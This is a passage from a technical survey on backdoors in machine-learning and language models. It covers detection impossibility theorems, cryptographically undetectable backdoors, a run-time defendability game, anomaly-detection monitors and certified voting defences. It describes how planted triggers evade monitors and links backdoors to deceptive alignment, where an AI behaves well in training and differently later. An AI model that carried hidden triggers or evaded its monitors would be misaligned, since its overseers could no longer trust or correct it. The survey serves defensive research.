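Suppose there are a million possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws every poisoned example at random from those. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is then 0.999, but the detector has no information about which 1,000 the attacker picked. If it receives 20 poisoned examples and all of them are different, it can't distinguish them from 20 different clean examples, because every set of 20 different examples is equally likely in both cases.

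The only clue is repetition, because draws from a pool of 1,000 soon produce the same example twice, whereas draws from a million rarely do. In the birthday problem, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. For the same reason, repeats from the pool of 1,000 become likely after roughly 32 draws, the square root of 1,000. With α = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of about 40 examples.

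For real datasets, the number of possible examples is usually enormous. The table shows the minimum that Pichler and colleagues calculate for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2 million | about 10¹ (59 by the formula) |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
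| MNIST | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| ImageNet | 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, too few for a universal detector in this sense to exist. Iris has 150 flowers, more than the minimum of 59, but exceeding the minimum doesn't guarantee that a detector exists. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible with enough data, but their proof requires a number of examples roughly proportional to |X|², which for Iris is about 4 × 10¹³, even if the attacker has poisoned everything. The two results don't settle whether detection is possible for Iris with between 59 and 4 × 10¹³ examples.

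A nearly identical bound applies to runtime detection.

### A detector that looks in one direction

Pichler and colleagues give a small example of how a particular detector can fail. Clean points labelled +1 are scattered around (1, 1) in a plane, and those labelled −1 around (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, which puts both groups around (1, 1), and then projects the points onto one fixed line. It uses a standard statistical test to check whether the projected values look like those of clean data.

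An attacker who knows the line can change the data in ways that leave these values looking normal. Pichler and colleagues used this approach to poison half of a set of 150 points, including their labels. The trained classifier drew a quite different boundary between the two classes, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, well above the usual 0.05 threshold below which it would raise an alarm.

A second projection at a right angle to the first would have easily exposed the change. In two dimensions, that would leave the attacker no direction in which to hide it. But a network's representation has thousands of dimensions, so a detector that checks a few directions leaves many others unchecked. Spectral signatures also score each class along a single direction, but they compute that direction from the data, so an attacker can't simply look it up in advance.

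### How far the theorem reaches

Pichler and colleagues call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

The proof uses clean data in which every possible example is equally likely, but the same reasoning works if the clean data are spread evenly over any large set. This matters for CIFAR-10 because almost every possible image is random static, and a detector for photographs doesn't have to work on static. Restricting the data to photographs does not by itself make universal detection feasible. If there were only 10¹⁰⁰ plausible photographs, all equally likely, a universal detector would still need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ training images.

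A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not require the backdoor to work. Its condition concerns only the distance between two distributions. In the proof, the poisoned examples are a random selection of ordinary ones, with no common pattern that a network could learn and apply to new inputs, so a defender who overlooked them would probably lose little. The projection example does involve a change that affects the classifier, but it defeats one known detector, not all detectors at once.

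A backdoor works only if the network can learn it from the poisoned examples. This restricts the attacker's choice of Q, possibly by a great deal, and the theorem does not rule out a detector that exploits the restriction. It rules out only a guarantee that assumes nothing more than a difference between the poisoned and clean data.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that, for some restricted sets of distributions, a detector can learn from clean examples alone to recognise data from a different source. With enough clean examples, a Type 1 detector can then do practically as well as a Type 3 detector, which knows both distributions exactly. Whether this holds for a given application depends on how restricted the clean data and the plausible attacks are.

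### Backdoors that cryptography hides

Pichler and colleagues allow the detector unlimited computing power and show that it still has too little data. Most cryptographic results instead let the detector see a great deal, sometimes the entire model, but require it to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the threat with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from one trained honestly.

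Their most general result applies to any classifier, but only against a detector that can send inputs and read the answers, not one that can also read the weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under this assumption, nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and even someone who has seen other triggered inputs can't make a new one.

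Two further results hold even when the detector can read the weights and the training data, but they cover only simple networks that start from random features of the input. One covers the random Fourier features method, and the other covers a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

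The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step between two of its points. The proof for the ReLU network assumes that Sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA here means deciding whether data that look like pure noise vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from planted clique, the problem of detecting a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random network.

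The spectral signatures defence also looks for a direction of excess variance, but it works only when the excess is large. In the cryptographic backdoor, the excess is so small that, if the assumption is right, no efficient method can find it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether someone without the key could fool the model equally well by other means. For the lattice-based backdoor, an outsider can do this better than the attacker who holds the key, so the backdoor gives the attacker no special power even though it is undetectable.

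### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether a backdoor can be undetectable in general models when the detector has full access. Two other papers from 2026 answer parts of this question.

Choudhary and colleagues study attackers who backdoor pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, by editing the weights of the final layers. They prove that if Sparse PCA is hard, an efficient detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as these layers become wider, even if the detector is given every weight and the general method of attack.

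The proof compares the backdoored model with a "clean" model made by adding random noise to the same weights of the original, rather than with a normally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough because, if the original model is sufficiently confident in its predictions, the noise changes none of them, so a sound detector has to accept the noisy model as clean. This holds for a detector that judges a model only by its behaviour. But a platform could also reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, or compare an upload with a trusted copy of the original, and the theorem would not apply to either rule.

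In the experiments, the backdoor worked more than 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A defender who knew the original accuracy could notice a loss at the upper end of this range, but someone who receives only the edited model doesn't have that figure for comparison.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result applies to any type of deep network that meets three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated.

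Their backdoor is undetectable in a stronger sense, because the proof does not limit the detector's computing power. If the first layer turns n input values into m outputs, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of the order of

√(m/n)

apart from logarithmic factors, and no detector can have a larger advantage than this distance. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, for example, √(m/n) is 0.01. The advantage is small but not zero, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient detector can achieve something close to it.

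Unlike most backdoors, this one lets its owner change any input considerably while the model's output stays almost the same, so the altered input could pass for the original. But the owner can't choose an arbitrary output, so the theorem does not cover the classic trigger that sends every image to one class.

Honest networks of this kind also give nearly equal outputs for some pairs of very different inputs, but nobody can find these pairs efficiently if the usual lattice assumptions hold. The attacker's only advantage is knowing some of these pairs, which, as in the tennis ball example, would exist without the attack.

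The table compares the five results.

| Networks | What the attacker controls | What the detector may see | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The finished model | Answers to its queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | Random numbers in training | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Random numbers in training | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
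| Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights of the final layers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Random numbers in the first layer | The whole model | None |

None of these results covers a language model trained in the usual way when the detector has full access to it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues that does extend to language models. However, it relies on a technique for making programs unreadable and requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits, which is far from how anyone builds them today.

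### An attacker who can only poison data

In all five results, the attacker controls the training run or the weights. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset has less freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would not produce undetectable backdoors, because spectral filters had worked well against it. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks have since evaded a few such filters, which weakens that evidence but does not prove that poisoning can produce undetectable backdoors.

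Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the attacker conveys the rule for which inputs count as triggered only through the labels of poisoned examples, the rule cannot be too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of examples, each marked as triggered or not. The training run has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender can learn it by running the same training procedure on the marked ones.

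Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The proof is about reconstructing the rule from inputs already known to be triggered or not. It doesn't give the defender a detector, because a defender who only suspects a backdoor usually has no triggered inputs. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule, or who choose the model's function directly, as in the runtime game described earlier. The argument about hats on cats still holds, since a trigger can be easy to learn and still look innocent.

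### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

It may be possible to prevent or disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. This would stop attacks that tamper with randomness, but such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. They also help only if the client knows which algorithm to ask for, and many clients are paying the company because they lack that expertise.

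Further training by the client is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some models, but not reliably.

A third possibility is to add random noise to each input, which can stop a small trigger from working. The defender has to know roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can overcome it with a larger trigger, and enough noise to stop that trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

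### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

It no longer looks safe to assume that neural networks won't break standardised cryptographic methods. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neural networks had not broken any and that nobody expected them to. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

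The result based on digital signatures would still hold if any particular signature scheme were broken, because it requires only that some secure scheme exists. An attacker could replace the broken scheme with a secure one.

The lattice assumptions are harder to assess. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. This is mildly reassuring, because Bogdanov and colleagues trace the hardness behind their result to the lattice problems used in post-quantum cryptography. But a safe standard does not show that every lattice problem the backdoor proofs rely on is hard. Anthropic's separate papers on lattice cryptography, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the weaknesses, bear more directly on the question.

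Internet security does not depend on Sparse PCA or planted clique, so neither announcement is evidence for or against their hardness. For the same reason, codebreakers have had less incentive to attack these problems than signatures. An efficient algorithm for Sparse PCA would remove the guarantee for the ReLU networks and the pre-trained classifiers, and it might also detect their backdoors.

Such a discovery could not make the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues detectable, because their proof of undetectability doesn't assume that any problem is hard. They use the hardness of lattice problems only to show that outsiders can't exploit the same weakness. If those problems turned out to be easy, anyone could find very different inputs with nearly equal outputs, in honest networks as well as backdoored ones.

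## Can a backdoor be stopped at run time without knowing the trigger?

A defender who checks inputs as they arrive has to recognise the trigger but doesn't have to search for it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game and prove when the defender can win.

### The game

The game uses functions that answer yes or no. This is less restrictive than it seems, because one can read a longer output one bit at a time. All the functions come from a fixed class, such as everything that a network of a certain design can compute with some setting of its weights. There are four moves:

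1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender then accepts or rejects the input.

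The defender wins if it accepts the random input or rejects the trigger. It also wins automatically if it receives an f* that breaks the rules. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger in this game is a whole input, not a phrase or patch within one. It is drawn at random from the same distribution as every other input, so filtering out strange-looking inputs does not help. The defender can read all of the function they receive and run it on random inputs, but has no correct answers to compare its outputs with.

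### Why chance has to draw the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker could take two functions that agree on almost all inputs, call one the original, and choose an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was the original.

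The order of the moves also matters. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, all equally likely, and each function in the class answers yes to exactly one of them. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could make f answer yes only to x* and f* answer yes only to some other input, chosen at random. The two functions would differ on only two of the million inputs. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that answers yes to one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so the two cases would look identical.

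In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original function f before x* is drawn at random. f will then almost certainly return no on x*, and the only function in the class that returns yes on x* is the one that returns no on everything else. The defender can reject any input that gets a yes, and will be wrong in about one game in a million.

Real attackers usually choose their triggers, as Khilar did with "Quartz ledger:". In the game, the attacker must instead be able to plant a backdoor for whichever ordinary input comes up.

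### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A set of k inputs can be labelled yes or no in 2ᵏ ways, and the class must contain a function for each labelling.

Functions that output yes when a number between 0 and 1 is above some threshold, and no otherwise, have VC dimension 1. They can label any single point either way, but none of them outputs yes for the lower of two points and no for the higher one. To change the output on x*, an attacker has to move the threshold past it, which also changes the output for every input in between. If inputs are spread evenly, the change stays within the limit only if x* lies within ε of the original threshold, which has probability at most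 2ε.

In a class with a VC dimension of d, by contrast, there are d inputs whose labels an attacker can change one at a time. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is at least

1 − 15dε

and at most

1 − ½(d − 1)ε

except that it never falls below ½, which the defender can reach by guessing.

The upper limit comes from a specific attacker, who gives d − 1 of these inputs a probability of ε each and labels them at random. If x* is drawn from among them, the attacker flips its label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess. The probability that x* is one of these d − 1 inputs is (d − 1)ε, and the defender then loses half the time.

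### Learn, predict and vote

The lower limit comes from a method that predicts how f would answer the input and rejects the input if the defender's function answers differently. The defender doesn't have f, but f* is almost the same function, so the defender can base the prediction on a small random sample of f*'s answers, which will usually contain none of the changed ones.

Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and records the function's answers. If the function is f*, the probability that any of these answers differs from f's is at most 200,000 × ε, or 20 per cent. The defender therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting a sample that contains only f's answers.

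A learning algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth uses this sample to predict the answer on the input under test. Its error rate on a random input is at most d divided by the sample size, which is 0.5 per cent here. This step of the proof also needs a random trigger, because the error rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* would choose one that the algorithm gets wrong.

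A single prediction isn't reliable enough, since one sample in five may contain a changed answer. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with new samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions disagree with the function's answer. The method can fail in three ways:

- **The defender has f but rejects the input.** On average, at most 0.5 per cent of the predictions are wrong, so more than half of them can be wrong in at most 1 per cent of games.
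- **The defender has f\* and too many samples contain changed answers.** On average at most a fifth of them do. With r votes, the probability that a quarter or more do is at most e^(−r/200).
- **The defender has f\* and the algorithm makes too many errors of its own.** By the same reasoning as for f, a quarter of the predictions can be wrong for this reason in at most 2 per cent of games.

If neither of the problems with f* affects a quarter of the votes, the majority is right. Each function comes up half the time, so the total probability of failure is at most

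½(1% + 2%) + ½e^(−r/200)

With 2,000 votes, the last term is about 0.002 per cent, and the total is 1.5 per cent. This agrees with the general formula, as 15 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.015. More votes would not reduce the 1.5 per cent, because the algorithm may get some inputs wrong whatever sample it is given. In total, the method uses 400 million answers from the suspect function.

### Smaller changes are easier to catch

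If the attacker changes fewer answers, the defender can use larger samples without picking up a changed one, which improves the predictions. If ε were one in ten million instead of one in a million, each vote could use two million inputs, and the failure rate would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 per cent. Spectral signatures, by contrast, miss backdoors when the poisoned share is too small.

These results concern different quantities. ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's answer, and it has no fixed relation to the trigger's size or the number of poisoned training examples.

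*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts a neural network's VC dimension close to its number of weights. For a network with a VC dimension of 10¹⁰, the same 1.5 per cent guarantee requires ε to be 10⁻¹³. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would then receive an affected prompt about once every 27 years. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, or one affected prompt every ten days, some attacker can reduce every defender to guessing.

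A secret phrase could easily be rare enough to satisfy the stricter condition. For real networks, the random trigger is probably a more serious obstacle than the size of ε. The bound may also be too pessimistic, because it covers the worst possible function and distribution. Neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, and a defence that works by learning would also benefit from needing fewer examples.

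### When the defender has limited time

The algorithm by Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, so the theorem proves that the defender has enough information but doesn't prove that they can use it in practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ. They assume ε is suitably small.

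A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any of its functions from random labelled examples, with high probability and to any desired accuracy. The defender can then use this algorithm for each vote, which makes the whole defence efficient. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold by constructing a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. However, the class is artificial, and they prove this in a setting where every program can access a shared random function.

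They also offer an alternative to repeated learning. The defender randomly draws a function close to the suspect function, with a probability that falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which the two differ. If the two functions give different answers on the input being checked, the defender rejects it. With a suitable starting distribution over functions, the bound on failure is worse by only a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, a defender might approximate this by varying the weights slightly, which would take much less compute than training thousands of new models.

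**Circuits.** Efficient defence is impossible for the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

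In the proof, the original circuit gives answers that look random, so nobody can predict one answer from the others. The backdoored circuit differs only on x*, and the scrambling hides that it treats this input specially. A polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. By the main theorem, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because ε is 2⁻ⁿ for n-bit inputs. A defender who had the secret key used to build the original circuit could also easily catch the backdoor, so records of how a model was made could help even if the model itself is unreadable.

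A decision tree tests one input variable at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can run the tree once on each input and reject any whose path tests too many different variables.

For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent, the defender rejects any input whose leaf has a probability of 0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ or less. The path to such a leaf tests at least 17 different variables. A random input reaches one of these leaves at most 1 per cent of the time, because there are at most 1,000 of them, each with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵.

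In the backdoored tree, the trigger x* almost always lands in a leaf that a random input reaches with probability below 10⁻⁵. The original and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that shares a leaf with x* in both trees. The probability of such an input is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities, so this product can't exceed ε, the limit on how often the trees may differ. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰ and the leaf in the original tree has a probability above 10⁻⁵, as it does at least 99 per cent of the time, the leaf in the backdoored tree must have a probability below 10⁻⁵.

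This defence examines how the tree arrives at its answer, without learning anything or needing a sample. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. They hope for more of them, partly because they study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. Such a system would choose when to act, so its trigger would not be random. Training a replacement might also reproduce the problem. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests changing the game to reflect these differences, for example by letting the attacker choose a trigger that meets some condition, or by showing the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

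Mechanistic defences can also fail. Extending the leaf check to logical formulas, by looking for gates (the formula's basic operations) that receive a rare combination of inputs, would miss some backdoors. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula would expose the special case, but a defender would have to know how to rewrite it.

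### Correcting the answer without detecting anything

A defender can also try to produce an answer that the attacker could not have influenced, without deciding whether the input is a trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, as in a simple price model, and the supplied model is accurate on most inputs. The attacker may have changed the model's answer on a particular input x*, so the defender extrapolates from the model's answers at two other points on a straight line through x*. If the model outputs 10 at a distance of 4 from x* and 13 at a distance of 7 in the same direction, the answer at x* should be about 6, even if the model outputs 50 there. The defender repeats this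 with new pairs of points and takes the median, in case the attacker has also changed some of the other answers.

The defender must choose pairs in which each point, considered by itself, is a uniformly random input, because the model is known to be accurate only on most such inputs. Points close to x* would be unsafe, because an attacker could change all the answers around x* without noticeably affecting average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over small changes to the input, is open to this attack.

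Their results cover three kinds of functions, all with uniformly distributed inputs:

- **Nearly linear functions.** The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries to the model does not depend on the number of input variables n. But errors grow in proportion to n. With 100 variables, a corrected answer is within 1 of the ideal answer only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. A refined method reduces the growth to about n^0.9, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.
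- **Nearly polynomial functions.** For a polynomial of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on each line. The error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, constants aside, which for 100 variables and degree 2 is already 160,000.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These take strings of bits as input and are sums of parity functions, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. No term in the sum may be too small. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender queries the supplied model to find out which parities matter, then uses labelled examples to estimate their weights.

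In the Fourier-heavy case, the attacker can't affect which important parities the defender finds without making the model noticeably inaccurate, and the weights come from data the attacker doesn't control. The defender gets a whole clean model, whose distribution is almost the same whatever model the attacker supplied. The linear and polynomial methods correct one answer at a time, with a weaker guarantee. Each corrected answer will almost certainly lie within a fixed distance of an ideal answer that doesn't depend on the attacker, but with the basic linear method the attacker can still choose where within that distance it falls.

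These methods guarantee an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker could not single out for manipulation, but they do not guarantee the true answer for x*. The defender must know in advance what kind of function describes the correct answers, but can verify the supplied model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples.

| | Defendability game | Removal without detection |
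|---|---|---|
| Who determines the inputs and correct answers | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the input under attack | Chance | The attacker |
| The defender's access to the model | Complete | Queries only |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | Some methods need them |
| The defender's task | Decide whether the input is a trigger | Give an answer free of the attacker's influence, up to a stated error |

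Goldwasser and colleagues can let the attacker choose the input because they know something about the correct answers. If those answers are nearly linear, a model with an exception at one point is suspicious, so the two functions are no longer interchangeable. Nobody has a comparable description of the correct answers for photographs or conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be removed without being detected, but their work is some way from a defence for a language model.

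### Flagging unusual activity inside a network

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the idea behind the leaf check to neural networks. The defender collects trusted inputs, records how the model processes them, and flags any new input that the model seems to process differently. The defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or understand the processing in either case.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors were given only easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions with new names. With only one name of each kind, detection was mostly easier, probably because the detectors were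 detecting the name instead of the behaviour.

A typical detector measured how far the model's activations were from the trusted average, relative to their normal variation in each direction. Other detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on three of the tasks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
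|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Some of Llama's low scores on other tasks occurred because it had not learned the faulty rule, so there was nothing to detect. That explanation doesn't apply to populations and sentiment, where it had learned the rules. A defender also couldn't count on getting the scores in the "best" columns, since finding the best detector requires examples of the faulty behaviour. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so combining them would probably add little.

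Later results are better, though on different tests. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how much the activations change from one layer to the next just before the model starts to answer. For each layer, they calculate

s = ‖(change − μ) / σ‖

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change over 200 clean prompts, taken separately for each dimension. They then combine the scores of all layers, because the strongest signal appeared in different layers in different models.

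Min and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two planted behaviours and seven attacks, in 56 combinations. On average, between 0.7 and 4.2 per cent of triggered prompts got past the monitor, depending on the model. These averages leave out two combinations in which about 77 per cent got past. The researchers excluded them because the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so there was no clear difference to detect. Including them raises the averages for the two affected models from 4.2 to 9.4 per cent and from 1.3 to 6.8 per cent.

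The monitor adds almost no computing time, but it blocks 12 to 16 per cent of clean prompts, which few companies would accept for a public chatbot. The 200 clean prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. An adaptive attacker can train the backdoor to keep the score low. In tests of three attacks modified this way, the monitor still stopped nearly all triggered prompts for one attack, but in the worst case about three quarters got through.

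### Comparing effects instead of activations

An attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal when the trigger is present. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore use the model's loss instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on trusted inputs and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the model moves from its original answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer.

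If the model recognises an aeroplane by its wings, changes to the model that disturb its wing detector will also affect its answers on other aeroplanes, so the losses will rise and fall together. The losses will be much less correlated if a checkerboard trigger made the model answer "aeroplane". A low average correlation with the trusted inputs is therefore a warning sign of a backdoor. Like the defence in the game that needs less computation, the method samples functions close to the suspect model, but it measures correlations instead of checking whether the functions disagree.

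Keenan and colleagues compare image defences by a rating equal to

(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with negative changes counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one approaches 1. In 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5 per cent poison, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best older defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. For each detector they used the threshold with the highest rating, which a real defender couldn't determine without triggered examples.

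At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the average rating was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older method. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated, because even a perfect defence scores 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30 per cent of the time without any defence.

The advantage was clearest in language models. In one test, the model turned hostile if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, so there was no fixed phrase to find. Four detectors based on activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, while the new method reached 0.98. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the new method reached 1.00 and the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.91. But the disguise was designed to evade detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who targets the correlations.

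The method needs several runs of the model and additional gradient calculations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs flagged by a monitor that takes less computation. It also needs trusted examples that the model both answers correctly and processes normally. The set can contain a few mistakes, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of it contained the trigger.

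### Does a backdoor have to use unusual machinery?

Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a signal: a backdoor must not disturb ordinary answers, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that ordinary answers hardly use. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this. It studies three language models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during the original training. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German.

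Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor apparently works by activating the model's normal language components. The researchers warn that detectors which look for abnormal activations may miss such backdoors, especially those planted in the original training.

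The blind spot may be only partial. The models recognised the trigger in their early layers, before these language heads became involved, and a sudden switch to French after an English prompt might look unusual even if every component involved is normal. Also, these models could already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

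A defender can avoid the question by looking at what the model writes. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model is clean, it won't predict the backdoor's behaviour, so the share of accepted tokens changes when a trigger is present. The large model checks these tokens anyway, so the test needs no extra model computation. The researchers argue that an attacker can't suppress this signal without weakening the backdoor. The signal would probably be faint for a backdoor like the capital-city one, which may change only one word of the answer.

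*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a signal inside the model. Its test backdoor responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted prompts into 518 groups of ten, and two groups on related subjects stood out sharply, though neither contained the trigger. A defender could notice a problem in that area without guessing the exact trigger. When the researchers added a penalty during training to hide the signal, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor.

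## What can be guaranteed if only the number of poisoned examples is limited?

A defence can also limit how much a few training examples can influence the model, whatever the backdoor looks like. For example, it might ensure that an attacker can't change an answer by tampering with 100 or fewer examples, whether the trigger is a patch, a phrase or a writing style, and whether or not the labels are correct. A certificate is a proof that tampering with up to a given number of examples can't change one particular prediction.

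### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on each input, and DPA outputs the most common answer. A hash, a number computed from the example itself, determines which part each example goes into. For images, the hash is the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by k. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part, and at most one model's vote. Training also has to be repeatable, because otherwise a model's vote could change even when its data stayed the same. DPA makes it repeatable by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random numbers used in training.

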